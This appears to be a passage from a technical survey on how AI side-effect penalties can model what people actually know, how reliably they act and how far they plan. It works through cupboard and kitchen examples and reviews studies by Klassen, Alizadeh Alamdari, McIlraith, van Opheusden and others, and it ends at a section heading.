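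The next table compares these conditions after the AI system has changed the code of cupboard A and thrown away the note. The phone call works as before.

| What the person believes | What the person does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the new code | Dials it | 0.99 |
| Knows that they don't know the code | Calls, then dials | 0.755 |
| Thinks the old code still works | Dials the old code, then calls | 0.748 |
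| Knows that they don't know the code, but never thinks of calling | Tries every code | 0.0099 |
| Thinks the old code still works | Dials it, decides that the lock is broken and gives up | 0 |

A false belief barely reduces what a person can effectively reach if they correct it quickly, but eliminates it if they draw the wrong conclusion from the failure. Whether the person thinks of calling makes a difference of about 0.745, even though the phone is there either way.

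Designers rarely know whether an option will occur to someone, but they can average over the possibilities. Suppose a sticker on the cupboard gives a number to call for forgotten codes. Everyone who sees the sticker thinks of calling, and without it only three people in ten do. Removing the sticker reduces the value from 0.755 to 0.3 · 0.755 + 0.7 · 0.0099, or about 0.23. The loss is 0.52 even if everyone has the number saved in their phone.

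Standard formal models of belief handle these cases poorly. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out that in classical logics of knowledge and belief, people believe everything that follows from what they believe. Real people overlook consequences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things. A model that assumes the person draws every inference will therefore overstate what they can reach, even if it is right about everything they have seen.

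### Values that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, a state-value function V(s) gives the expected result of starting in state s and following a policy. This works when the policy chooses actions based on the state. A person who sees only part of the state chooses based on what they have observed, and two people in the same room may have observed different things.

Suppose the note has been burned and the code is 4182. One person read the note yesterday and another never saw it. The lock, the cupboards and the room are in the same state for both, but the value is 0.99 for the first person and close to zero for the second if they try codes in order from 0000. V(s) would have to take both values, so it is not well defined.

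One could include the contents of the person's memory in the state, but the AI system's description of the room normally leaves this out. Klassen and colleagues instead use a history-state value function, which they take from work by Baisero and Amato. V(h, s) depends on both the observation history h and the state s, because h determines what the person will do and s determines how the world will respond. For reaching a goal G, it is 1 if s is in G, and otherwise

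V(h, s) = γ · average of V(h′, s′)

The average is over the actions the person might take under their policy given history h, and over the possible results of those actions. Here s′ is the next state and h′ is h with the latest action and observation added. If the person would really follow this policy for G, then V(h, s) is their effective reachability for G.

The function must depend on the state as well as the history. For the person who counts up from 0000, V(h, s) is 0.99 if the code is 0000 and practically zero if it is 9999, although their history is the same in both cases. An AI system that can see the code could use the value for the true state. But it will rarely know the order in which the person would try the codes, and if it considers every order equally likely, V(h, s) is 0.0099 for every code.

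This separation also allows for false beliefs. The history can lead the person to dial the old code while the state contains the new one, and the function gives the result. The designer doesn't need to describe the person's beliefs explicitly, as long as the policy responds to each history as the person would.

### An objective that accounts for the person's knowledge

Klassen and colleagues apply history-state values to what they call epistemic side effects, changes to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the AI system's objective did not call for. The system can cause false beliefs by giving misinformation, by doing something that leads an onlooker to the wrong conclusion, or by changing the world when nobody is looking. It can cause ignorance by moving things to unknown places. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs, as when an assistant correctly tells someone that a mall is open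 and they catch a disease there. McIlraith thinks these effects could be more dangerous than physical ones, because nobody can directly observe another person's beliefs to see that something has gone wrong.

Their method adds the person's prospects to the robot's reward at the end of its task. The robot acts first and sees everything, and the person acts afterward with partial sight. At each step the robot receives

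r′ = α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) if s_{t+1} doesn't end the task

r′ = α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s_{t+1})] if it does

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward for taking action a_t in state s_t and arriving in s_{t+1}. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own task and the person's prospects count. The history h contains whatever the person observed while the robot was working, and is empty if they saw nothing. V is the total reward the person can expect, which is more general than the chance and speed of reaching one goal. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, so E averages V over the things they might want.

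This formula also rewards the robot for improving the person's situation. To make it only discourage harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing E[V(h, s_{t+1})] with the smaller of that value and the person's expected value at the start. This uses a starting-state baseline, but makes the comparison after averaging over the person's possible goals. Unlike relative reachability, it therefore lets the robot offset a loss on one goal with a gain on another.

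### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The robot has to prepare a meal, and then the person comes in to do their own task. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. The robot and the person each lose one point for every action they take.

The researchers compared three robots trained in the same way with different rewards. The first used the augmented reward with a person who had partial sight. The second had only its task reward. The third used the augmented reward but assumed the person could see everything.

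In experiments A, B and C, the corner cupboard contains cooking utensils and the right-hand cupboard contains dishes. The robot needs both for the meal and can leave them in either cupboard afterward. The person wants either the utensils or the dishes and expects to find them in their original places. The robot assigns equal probability to the two possibilities.

- In A, the person wants the dishes, and looks in the other cupboard if the first one doesn't contain them.
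- In B, the person wants the utensils and searches in the same way.
- In C, the person wants the dishes but never checks more than one cupboard. The robot doesn't know this.
- In D, the floor is wet. The person can't see this, but there is a warning sign, which will fall over if the robot takes the short route across it. A person who slips loses 10 points.
- In E, the person only needs to go to the fridge. The right-hand cupboard contains expired food that the person doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired, and eats it. This costs three points in time and five for getting sick.

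The table gives the points that the person lost in each experiment because of what the robot did.

| The robot's reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and a person with partial sight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task only | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Task and a person with full sight | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

The robot with only its task reward puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. In experiment A, the person goes to the wrong cupboard first and loses seven points. In experiment C, the person looks in the right-hand cupboard, finds no dishes and never completes the task, which the researchers record as minus infinity. The dishes are in the same place in both experiments, and only the person's way of searching differs.

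The robot that assumes the person has full sight puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, because a person who knew where things were could reach them there in fewer steps. This does no harm in A and C, where the person wants the dishes and goes to that cupboard anyway. In B the person loses one point, whereas they lose none with the robot that ignores them. The effect is small and appears in only one layout, but it shows that modelling a person as having full sight can be worse than not modelling them at all.

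Assuming full sight does much more damage in D. The robot knocks over the sign because a person who could see the wet floor wouldn't need it. In E, the robot leaves the cupboard open because a person who could see everything would already know about the food, so closing the cupboard would change nothing. Only the robot that models partial sight spends two extra steps going around the sign and one step closing the cupboard.

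Experiment E is the least reassuring of the five successes. The robot protects the person by keeping a true fact from them, but the expired food is still in the cupboard, where they could find it the next time they look. They would be better off knowing that the food is there and has expired, but the robot has no way to tell them.

### How far the kitchen results go

The perfect scores in the first row depend heavily on the setup. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and computed the relevant values from them, so the robot's model was accurate or, in C, close enough. The mistake in C didn't matter because putting everything back where it was works equally well whether the person checks one cupboard or two. If the best choice had depended on how many cupboards the person checks, the robot would have had no way to make it.

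One of the results also depends on the weight α₂, which the researchers set to 4.01. In A and B, the robot chooses between returning everything to its place and putting it all in the right-hand cupboard. Under the second option, a person who wants utensils loses one point and a person who wants dishes loses nothing, so the expected loss is half a point, or 2.005 after weighting. The robot will therefore return the utensils only if doing so takes it no more than two extra steps, and in a slightly larger kitchen it could have left the person to search, even with the same weight.

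The infinite loss in C raises another problem with using total reward. If the robot had given even a tiny probability to a person who checks only one cupboard, any arrangement in which that person fails would have had an expected value of minus infinity, and no weight on the robot's own task could have outweighed it. Effective reachability avoids this problem because it lies between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a goal unreachable lowers expected reachability by at most 0.001 before weighting.

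An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests how a robot could do without hand-written policies. If the robot knows what the person can observe, and the two have equivalent actions, it can simulate the person. It samples rewards the person might have, uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for each, and estimates the resulting values. But the simulated person will tend toward the best policy their observations allow, so this method gives the history value rather than effective reachability. It would probably not produce the person in C, who fails because they don't look in the second cupboard. Estimating real habits and beliefs requires evidence of how people behave.

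The order of events also seriously restricts the experiments. The robot finishes and leaves before the person arrives, so the person can't ask where the dishes are, and the robot never has to respond to someone who is already searching. The robot can't leave a message either. In a real kitchen, telling the person where things are would often take less effort than returning them, and the experiments don't test whether a robot could choose sensibly between the two.

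All five experiments use one small grid in which the outcome of every action is certain. In a checklist attached to the workshop version, Klassen and colleagues ticked a box for findings that rest on strong assumptions, lack leading-edge tasks or models, or are highly sensitive to settings. The experiments show that a robot needs some model of the person's knowledge to avoid certain harms, but they provide little evidence about how well the method would work with a model learned from real people.

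### Representing beliefs explicitly

The method detects a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected reward. It also handles goals about knowledge poorly, such as finding out where the dishes are. A designer can address both problems by including people's beliefs in the description of the world.

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith do this for planning problems. Their planner must achieve a goal, and it also has a list of weighted preferences about what other agents should believe. For instance, a robot may have to move an object to the kitchen, with a preference that Bob should know where it is. The preferences can also be general. A designer could ask for every agent to have true beliefs about every fact in the model, or give misconceptions a negative weight. The researchers translate the problem into an ordinary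 planning problem so that existing programs can solve it.

They tested this on problems in which agents walk around and make announcements that may be false. In a problem with three agents, the shortest plan they report for the goal alone had five actions. When preferences for true beliefs were added, the planner found a plan with six. In the largest problem, which had eight agents, the plan grew from seven actions to 32 and satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. At most 64 could be satisfied, because for each fact the list included one preference for believing it and another for believing its opposite. The researchers don't report how many preferences the goal-only plans satisfied, so we can't tell how many more the longer plans satisfied.

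A person can have many true beliefs without having the particular knowledge they need. Someone could correctly believe 60 facts about a room and still not know the code to the cupboard they want to open. For a penalty on lost options, explicit beliefs are more useful as part of the person model, where each belief's value depends on what it lets the person do. Explicit beliefs also let the model treat knowledge as a goal in itself. An AI system that moves the dishes is then penalised if the person wants to know where the dishes are and can no longer easily find out.

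## Modelling skill and planning ability

Suppose the room has a third cupboard, C, which opens when someone slides the numbered tiles on its door into the right order. The shortest solution takes forty moves. Unlike at cupboard B, the person has all the information they need, because they can see every tile and know the rules. Many people would still give up before opening the cupboard.

A person could fail to solve a sliding-tile puzzle in two ways. Someone with trembling hands may know which tile to push next but push the one beside it. Practice helps them, but a list of the forty moves doesn't. Someone with steady hands may be able to push any tile they choose but not know which moves lead to the solution. They need only the list, or perhaps more time to think.

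An AI system can make either problem worse. If it greases the tiles, people slip more often, and if it throws away the list, anyone who can't work out the moves loses access to the cupboard. For someone who never slips and always finds the shortest solution, reachability stays at 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, after both changes.

The effects of limited planning ability and limited skill also multiply. Someone who finds a working plan half the time, and carries out such a plan correctly 35% of the time, succeeds 17.5% of the time. Showing them the plan raises this only to 35%.

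### Slips and the chance to undo them

Execution reliability is the chance that a person carries out a step as intended. If a plan has n steps, each with reliability p, and a single slip ruins it, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, ten steps succeed about 35% of the time and twenty steps about 12%. A little practice can therefore matter a great deal on a long task, since raising reliability from 90% to 98% lifts the twenty-step plan's chance of success from 12% to 67%.

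This calculation assumes that slips are independent. Suppose someone never slips on good days, slips on one step in five on bad days, and has as many good days as bad ones. Their average reliability is still 90%, but they complete the ten-step plan 55% of the time. A designer who measures single steps and raises the average to the tenth power will underestimate this person's chance of completing the plan.

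The calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. If a slip only wastes a step, the person tries again, and the value v of getting one step done satisfies

v = γ(p + (1 − p)v), which gives v = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, v is about 0.989, almost the same as the 0.99 of someone who never slips. An n-step plan is then worth vⁿ. The next table compares this with cases where a slip has harsher consequences, using the same p and γ.

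| What happens after a slip | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| The person never slips | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| They repeat the step | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| They go back to the beginning | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| The attempt is over | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Being able to undo mistakes can greatly increase what a person can achieve. Suppose a person is assembling shelves in twenty steps and can unscrew any part they put in the wrong place. If the AI system replaces the screws with fast-setting glue, the value for this person falls from 0.80 to 0.10. A model that assumes the person never makes mistakes gives 0.82 before and after, so the penalty would be zero. The person must also notice a mistake to undo it. If they usually discover a misplaced part only at the end, a designer who assumes they can repeat a step will overstate what they can reach.

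The designer can model slips as part of the actions or as part of the person's policy. Moore counted skill as a physical condition, and a designer who follows him could give the action "push tile 7" a one-in-ten chance of moving tile 8. Physical reachability would then already include the slips. If the slips are in the policy instead, the model's actions always work as intended. The policy's value is the same either way as long as the designer doesn't count the slips twice, but only the second choice shows how much of the gap between physical and effective reachability is due to skill.

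### Keeping a skill startable

Modelling every movement of a person's hands is impractical, and for many purposes a designer can treat a whole skill as one unit. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to do this, called an option. An option has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it
- a policy to follow once it has started
- a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

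Baking bread could be an option that a person can start whenever there is flour in the kitchen and the oven works.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, use options to represent what other agents know how to do. Their reward has the same form as the one in the kitchen experiments on knowledge, where the robot receives something extra at the end of its task. In place of the person's expected reward, the extra term is

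γ · α₂ · sum over options o of P(o) · start(o, s)

P(o) is the probability that someone will try option o next, and start(o, s) is 1 if they can start it in the final state s and 0 otherwise. If the list contains only options that people could start before the robot acted, the term rewards the robot for preserving their abilities.

In their test, a robot fetches a package from a locked mail room and then has to leave the only key in one of three places. Five other agents may need the key later, but two of the places are in rooms that some of them can't enter. The robot loses a point per step and considers all five equally likely to come next.

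| Weight α₂ | Where the robot leaves the key | Agents who can start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | Room 2 | 4 of 5 |
| 25 | The common area, far away | 5 of 5 |

As in the kitchen example, the outcome depends on the weight. If we ignore discounting, including the fifth agent is worth one step of walking at a weight of 5 and five steps at a weight of 25.

The start set has to describe the person who will use the skill. In one kitchen task in *Be Considerate*, the robot leaves traces of peanut behind, and the next cook is allergic. A robot that modelled the next cook as itself wiped the kitchen down in one step, which still left the allergic person unable to cook. The robot that modelled the actual person took two steps to disinfect the kitchen.

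Being able to start a skill is a much weaker condition than being likely to succeed at it. If the AI system takes away the oven thermometer, the person can still begin to bake, so start(o, s) stays at 1 even if their success rate falls from 90% to 50%. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give another version that multiplies start(o, s) by the value the person can expect from the final state. If that value is the person's chance of success, the AI system would lose reward for taking the thermometer.

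A check at the end of the task also misses delays along the way. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, has two agents act at the same time in a workshop with one key. When the first agent gave the second agent's losses a small weight, it used the key and then returned it, and the second agent finished with −33 points. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second go first, and the second finished with −25. The key was eventually available in both cases, but waiting for it left the second agent eight points worse off.

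### Lost goals and lost plans

Someone who already has a plan doesn't need to find one, so an AI system can harm them by making the plan fail even if another route to the goal remains. Klassen and colleagues give this harm its own definition in their work on classical planning. Both of their definitions compare the state before the acting system's plan with the state after it:

- **Goal side effect:** some sequence of the other agent's actions led to goal G before, and no such sequence does now.
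- **Policy side effect:** a particular policy of the other agent led to G before, and the same policy doesn't now.

They illustrate the difference with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon on a grid. The truck wants to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Each of these three goals has one plan, which is a particular path across the grid.

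If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean as many as three cells after crossing them. One route that uses this ability leaves the beaver's planned path to the tree open and puts only the wood out of reach. The raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by its planned path. This route therefore blocks one goal but two plans.

A lost goal always means a lost plan. If the beaver's old plan still led to the wood, the beaver would still have a sequence of actions that reaches it, so the goal would not be lost. But a plan can be lost without the goal being lost, because other sequences of actions may still work, as they do for the raccoon.

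A policy in this sense is more flexible than a fixed list of moves. Klassen and colleagues work backward through a plan to find the conditions under which its last action would succeed, then its last two, and so on. The policy skips ahead to the latest point in the plan from which the remaining actions would still reach the goal. If the AI system has already chopped the onions, someone following a recipe can continue from the next line. If it has used up the onions, the policy specifies no action unless the rest of the recipe works without them.

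In this deterministic setting with γ at 1, a policy side effect is a loss of effective reachability for someone who never looks for another plan, while a goal side effect is a loss for someone who always finds one if it exists. Most people are somewhere in between. If the raccoon had a 70% chance of finding the other way to the fountain, blocking its path would reduce its effective reachability by 0.3. Counting lost plans would give a loss of 1, and counting lost goals would give 0.

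Klassen and colleagues then tested planners that minimize these losses. Besides the wildlife problem, they adapted three standard planning tasks. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* identifies the agents in these tasks as aircraft, floor-painting robots and warehouse hoists. The table adds up the results for ten problems, leaving out two that only add irrelevant objects to one of the others. For each of the last two planners, the researchers report only the measure it minimizes.

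| What the acting system minimizes | Plans lost, of 52 | Goals lost, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own task | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Lost plans | 11 | Not reported |
| Lost goals | Not reported | 1 |

Ordinary planning blocked most of the other agents' plans but left most of their goals possible. In seven of the ten problems, it blocked between two and five plans and no goals. A penalty on lost goals would have been zero there, however hard it was for the other agents to find new plans.

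Minimizing the number of changed facts was a poor substitute for either measure. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced that number from six to two but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. The robots can't stand on a painted tile, so painting one tile can matter more than several other changes.

In the wildlife problem, the planner that minimized lost plans found a route that blocks only one plan, fewer than the cleaning route described above. Every route blocks at least one goal, and each blocked goal means a lost plan, so this route blocks exactly one goal, the fewest possible. Protecting plans therefore doesn't always require a designer to give up extra goals.

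Both protections took much longer to compute than ordinary planning, which took about half a second per problem. Preserving plans took 5 to 10 seconds and preserving goals 14 to 97, plus up to 18 seconds to set up each problem. Preserving goals is slower because the planner has to solve every other agent's problem as well as its own. Irrelevant objects also slowed the planners down. Tripling the number of objects in one warehouse problem, without changing the task, raised the time to preserve plans from about 6 seconds to 159.

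The researchers acknowledge that these results depend heavily on the problems chosen. All the agents are simulated, and the researchers supplied the other agents' plans by hand. For a real person, the designer would have to predict which plans the person has and how well that person could replace a broken plan.

### Three models of planning

The models below differ in where a person's planning goes wrong. In one, the person judges every option correctly but doesn't always choose the best action; in another, they look only a fixed number of steps ahead; and in the last, they can do only a limited amount of thinking.

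**Noisy choice.** Let Q(a) be the reachability of the goal if the person takes action a now and acts perfectly afterward. The person picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(β · Q(b))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best action. The model is easy to compute once the designer has the action values Q, and it gives every action some probability.

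This model's weakness is that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much value the mistake loses. Suppose a person chooses between two doors. One leads to the goal in ten steps and has a Q of about 0.90, and the other leads to a dead end and has a Q of 0. With β at 5, the person takes the wrong door about 1% of the time. The model gives the same figure whether the dead end is one step behind the door or hidden around eight corners, although a real person would find the second case much harder.

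If the same person is in a straight corridor, ten steps from the goal, walking forward has a Q of 0.904 and stepping back has a Q of 0.886, because stepping back adds only two steps. With β still at 5, the person walks forward just 52% of the time, so they wander back and forth even though they can see the end of the corridor. For them to walk forward 95% of the time, β has to be about 160, but then they never take the wrong door, however well hidden the dead end is. No single value of β describes someone who walks straight down corridors but misses distant dead ends.

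Duplicating options also distorts the predictions of a noisy-choice model. Suppose a control panel has one button that works (a Q of 1) and one that does nothing useful (a Q of 0). With β at 2, the model predicts that the person presses the working button 88% of the time. With ten identical useless buttons instead of one, this falls to 42%. With two working buttons and one useless one, the chance of pressing a working button rises to 94%. Unlabelled buttons would confuse people, but this person knows what every button does, so the copies should make no difference. A designer can group identical actions and apply the noise to the groups, but someone has to decide which actions count as identical. The problem is more serious inside a penalty, because the number of buttons would affect the AI system's own reward.

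**Limited depth.** Here the person looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the planning depth d:

1. Consider every sequence of d actions.
2. Score the state at the end of each sequence, using a rough estimate if the goal is still further away.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence.
4. Start again from the new state.

This model handles the two doors more sensibly. A person with a planning depth of eight or more sees the dead end eight steps away and avoids it, while someone with a depth of five relies on the rough estimate. If the estimate is the same for both doors, the second person chooses at random.

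But the model handles long, easy tasks poorly. Without a good estimate, someone with a depth of five can't find the end of a ten-step corridor, let alone walk home. Treating a familiar skill such as walking home as a single step solves this, but depth then depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. For cupboard C, the result depends almost entirely on the estimate. A person who counts how many tiles are in place will often go wrong, because solving the puzzle can require moving a correctly placed tile out of the way.

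Looking further ahead doesn't always help, either. The planner in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) collects gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. It finds the shortest path through the next n gems, follows it and then plans again. A planner that looks five gems ahead can solve some problems that one looking six ahead cannot, because the shortest path through six gems may start differently and lead to a dead end. An AI system that uses such a planner to model a person could therefore predict that the person would do worse if they thought harder.

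**Limited budget.** The person can examine only so many possible situations before acting, but they choose which ones. A typical version works like this:

1. Estimate roughly how good each available action looks.
2. Discard the ones that look much worse than the best.
3. Extend the most promising line by one step and update the estimates.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then take the action that looks best.

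Suppose a planner can examine at most 1,200 situations and has ten possible actions at every step. Looking three steps ahead through every action means examining 1,110 situations, and a fourth step would add 10,000 more. A planner who considers only the two best-looking actions in each situation can look nine steps ahead by examining 1,022, but may discard an action that looks bad at first and is the only way to the goal.

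The budget model explains why crowded problems are harder than simple ones of the same length, which β and depth don't explain well. It also requires the most guesswork, because the designer has to specify the rough estimates, the rule for discarding actions and the point at which the person stops thinking, and different combinations can produce the same choices. A model that allocates its budget optimally would overestimate the person's planning ability, since working out what to think about is itself a hard problem.

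A side-effect penalty depends on how a model's predictions change when the AI system changes something. The table compares the models' predictions for the examples above.

| The AI system's change | Noisy choice | Limited depth | Limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a dead end from two steps away to eight | No change | Person misses it if d is below eight | Person misses it if the budget runs out first |
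| Adds useless buttons that the person recognizes | More mistakes | No change | Little change if the person discards them quickly |
| Lengthens a plain corridor from ten steps to twenty | More wandering | Person needs a good estimate or more depth | Little change |

A designer who only has time to model noisy choice should at least check whether the AI system can hide consequences further away, since that model can't account for the harm.

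### How people plan in experiments

The most detailed evidence on planning depth comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Participants played a version of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-nine board, trying to get four pieces in a row. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it completely.

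The researchers fitted a limited-budget model to each person's moves. It discards unpromising moves, adds noise to its estimates and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, such as three pieces in a row. For 40 people who played each other, the model's top choice matched 41% of the moves not used to fit it, which is far better than chance. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play the model had found when it stopped, counting both players' moves.

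In one experiment, 30 people played against a computer over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their rating rose by 90 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. They found similar trends among 1,000 users of a mobile app, whose planning depth increased by a little under one move over a hundred games. Neither group became slower, so extra thinking time can't explain the change.

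Practice can therefore improve planning as well as execution, so a designer can't conclude that someone lacked skill just because practice helped them. The researchers suggest that experienced players may recognize important patterns faster and so consider more positions in the same time. When they asked people to reconstruct boards from memory, stronger players were better at exactly the features that the model uses. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. If the researchers' explanation is right, the two are hard to separate.

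Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth rose with the limit, by roughly 0.6 moves between the shortest and the longest, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, people with more time also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit. This result is puzzling and rests on one small experiment, so it doesn't show that time never helps. But a designer shouldn't assume that a person will get better results just because the AI system has left them more time.

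The absolute depths need more caution than the trends. The model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, more than players themselves report. Its search stops at random, so it often continues after the choice is settled, and the estimates fall when the researchers use a more sensible stopping rule. Estimates for chess also vary widely. Eluchans and colleagues cite studies in which top players looked ahead between 3.6 and 5.4 moves on average, and another that found 13.8 for grandmasters.

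Eluchans and colleagues asked whether each person has a fixed planning depth. They gave people 90 of the gem problems on their phones, with 60 seconds for each. In some problems, always going to the nearest gem is good enough, while others require thinking up to eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end. The researchers compared the path each person took before first backtracking with the paths of eight planners, which looked between one and eight gems ahead.

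In each group of problems, the planner that best matched people was the one with the minimum depth needed to solve them. If people planned to a fixed depth, the same planner should have matched them best in every group. People seem to think only as far ahead as a problem requires, so a model with a constant depth will overstate their planning on easy problems and understate it on hard ones. They were still less likely to solve problems that needed more depth, so their planning is limited even though they adapt its depth to the problem.

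The analysis covers only 65 of the 160 people who signed up, because the others tried fewer than 80 problems. Those 65 may well have been more motivated or better at the task. People could also see the whole grid from the start and take back their moves, which made the task easier than most planning in daily life.

People also have ways to avoid searching. Eluchans and colleagues review evidence that people drop a whole line of thought once one step looks bad, divide a problem into smaller ones, or plan as far as a subgoal and work out the rest when they get there. A model that requires a complete plan before the first step would therefore rule out many things that people do successfully. But someone who plans only as far as the next subgoal will find out late that a route is blocked, perhaps too late to turn back.

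All of these people had some practice with the task, but Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who had none in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They created 121 board games by varying the rules of games like tic-tac-toe. 302 people then played each other at 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe itself, and no one played the same game twice. The study compared 9,892 of their moves with the predictions of three models. The first looked one step ahead, scored each move by how far it advanced the player's own goal or blocked the opponent's, and chose with some randomness, favouring higher scores. The second looked about five steps ahead and used a more sophisticated scoring method. The third chose moves at random.

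The one-step model fitted best. On average, it gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the five-step model did, and about twice that of random play. For 243 of the 302 players, it accounted for more than half of their moves. It did worse on games where making a row loses, and deeper versions caught up toward the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider. The five-step model also scored positions differently, so its poorer fit isn't entirely due to depth.

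So the best description of these beginners combines two of the models above, applying noise to a shallow look-ahead instead of to perfect Q-values. This avoids the main fault of plain noisy choice, because a trap several steps away no longer affects the person's decision. It still has the fault with duplicated options, which the experiment didn't test.

Together, the studies suggest that planning depth depends on both the person and the task, and that familiarity with the task matters a lot. If an AI system replaces someone's oven controls with a better set, an expert could still cook everything as before, but the owner may go from planning several steps ahead to planning one. This loss would shrink as the owner learned the new controls, but its size outside board games is unknown.

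## Estimating a person's limits and testing the estimate

Suppose the owner of the new oven controls stops baking bread. They may not know which dial sets the temperature, their fingers may slip on the buttons, or they may be unable to work out the order for setting the timer, the fan and the heat. They may also no longer like bread. The explanation matters because it determines what the AI system could still take away. If the system throws out the manual, that is a serious loss for someone who doesn't know the dials, but it makes no difference to someone who knows them well and no longer likes bread.

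The designer therefore has to estimate what the person believes, which steps they can perform and how far ahead they plan. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a model with four parts: the person's habits, how often they follow habit instead of thinking, a rationality parameter β for when they do think, and their beliefs about what other people will do. β can vary with the situation, but it has to cover both clumsy execution and limited thinking because the model has no separate parameter for either. A model like this could predict a person's success rate correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if the AI system greased the tiles on cupboard C or threw away the list of moves.

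### Why behavior alone is not enough

In the noisy-choice model, a person's choices depend on β · Q. If w is how much they want the goal, this becomes β · w · Q, so only the product of β and w affects their choices. In the two-door example, one door leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. Someone with a β of 5 who wants the goal half as much as usual takes the wrong door about 10% of the time. Someone with a β of 2.5 who wants it as much as usual does the same, so we couldn't tell the two people apart even after watching each of them choose a thousand times.

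Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the policy we observe, then

p(R) = π

Even perfect knowledge of π doesn't reveal R and p, because for every possible reward function there is some planner that turns it into π. Three of the simplest combinations are plainly absurd as descriptions of a human being:

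- The person gets a reward for exactly the actions they take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes exactly the actions they take, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The person wants nothing, and would behave in the same way whatever they wanted.

To calculate effective reachability, we need to know what the planner would do with a goal the person may not have, but the observed policy shows only what it does with the person's current goals. If the owner of the oven never bakes, at least two planners fit everything we have seen. One never bakes whatever the person wants, so the effective reachability of bread is zero. The other would bake perfectly if the person wanted bread, so the effective reachability is close to 1.

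Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help us find the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that already produces π needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three absurd combinations, so hardly any explanation is shorter. A realistic one is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. The claim that a realistic explanation is longer is plausible but not proven, and the result also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as picking the largest of several numbers, are short.

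The designer therefore has to add assumptions that can't be learned from any amount of observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people must already share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Setting the goal

A modest assumption of this kind is that people who agree to do a task, and are paid for succeeding, want to succeed. If a researcher pays someone for successfully baking a loaf, we know R reasonably well, and the person's behavior shows what their planner does with that goal. Ten tasks show this for ten goals, but for any other goal the designer still has to assume that the person's beliefs, skills and planning habits carry over.

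Records of ordinary behavior are less useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a designer can use logs of people's interactions to estimate how often they achieve their goals, provided that the logs record those goals. Without this information, different goals can look the same. In a simulation with eight actions and five possible goals, at least two goals had the same best action in about a third of 50,000 randomly generated situations. An observer couldn't have told those goals apart, even though the simulated person always chose the best action.

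Even logs that record goals are biased, because people mostly attempt things they expect to manage. Someone who has never dared to use the oven adds no oven failures to the log, so a model based on it will tend to overestimate people's ability to achieve goals they avoid.

Setting the goal doesn't show which of the person's limits caused a failure. Someone who wants to bake and fails may lack knowledge, skill or a plan. Each method below assumes that one kind of limit explains most of the mistakes, and then estimates that limit.

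### Inferring mistaken beliefs

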